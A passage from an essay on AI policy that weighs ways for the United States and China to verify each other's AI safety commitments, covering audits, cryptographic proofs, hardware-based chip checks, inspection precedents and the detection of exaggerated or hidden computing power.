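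They describe three approaches to verification that could complement each other. Roughly, these are audits and inspections (oversight-based), mathematical proofs about a computation (proof-based), and checks on chips and data centres (infrastructure-based). Combining them makes sense because they fail in different ways. An auditor can be misled, a proof covers only the computation someone chose to prove, and monitoring a data centre reveals nothing about unmonitored ones.

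The paper recommends more research and testing, and work with public authorities and companies, before anyone settles on a particular arrangement. It also recommends research on verification tools that both countries can trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, had already judged verification to be one of the more suitable subjects for joint work, because it need not help a rival build more dangerous models. The two papers share two authors, so their agreement is not independent support.

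American inspectors have little reason to trust a signature from a Huawei chip, or Chinese inspectors one from an Nvidia chip. If engineers from both countries designed and tested a joint tool, neither government would have to trust the other's manufacturers. The paper is about checking safety commitments. Its methods could also support a register of compute, but the two countries may be less willing to share that information because it would reveal their relative strength.

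### Objections and replies

Companies worry most about their weights, because a thief who copied them would have the model. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to the other without revealing the data. The Chinese scholar Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights. These methods would ease the trade-off between openness and security. But a developer could run the agreed program on a weaker model than the one it actually uses, so inspectors would also need proof that the two models were the same.

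Training compute may be less sensitive than companies suggest. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading American and Chinese developers already understand most of the industry's technical metrics, so publishing them would not change the balance between the two countries. This is a good reason to release the size of a training run, but a weaker one to release a full list of chips and their locations, which could help a saboteur.

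Civilian ownership need not prevent inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors routinely visit private chemical plants in China and the United States. American law lets officials seek a warrant if an owner refuses. Cloud companies would probably resist more than chemical companies did, because their machines hold customers' data. Inspecting chips in a third country would also require that country's consent.

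AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* acknowledges that inspections are hard to schedule when new AI capabilities appear unexpectedly, and suggests building the checks into chips. New chips take years to design, but they could spread quickly once in production. If every new chip included these checks from a certain date, and world AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made earlier would provide only about 9 per cent of that capacity two years later.

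Governments and companies also have reasons to lie. A Chinese company may exaggerate its computing power to attract customers, while the Chinese government may want to hide foreign chips that its companies obtained despite American controls. An accurate list of those chips would show Washington where the controls had failed. Bessent spoke in November of limiting remote access to chips, days after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an agreement can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable limits. This is right in principle, but each side still needs a way to detect false figures.

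Exaggeration is much easier to detect than concealment. If a country claimed to have a million H100s, inspectors could set it a calculation that only a million H100s could finish in an hour. A correct answer on time would prove that it had at least that much computing power, but no calculation could rule out more, because the country could leave its other chips switched off.
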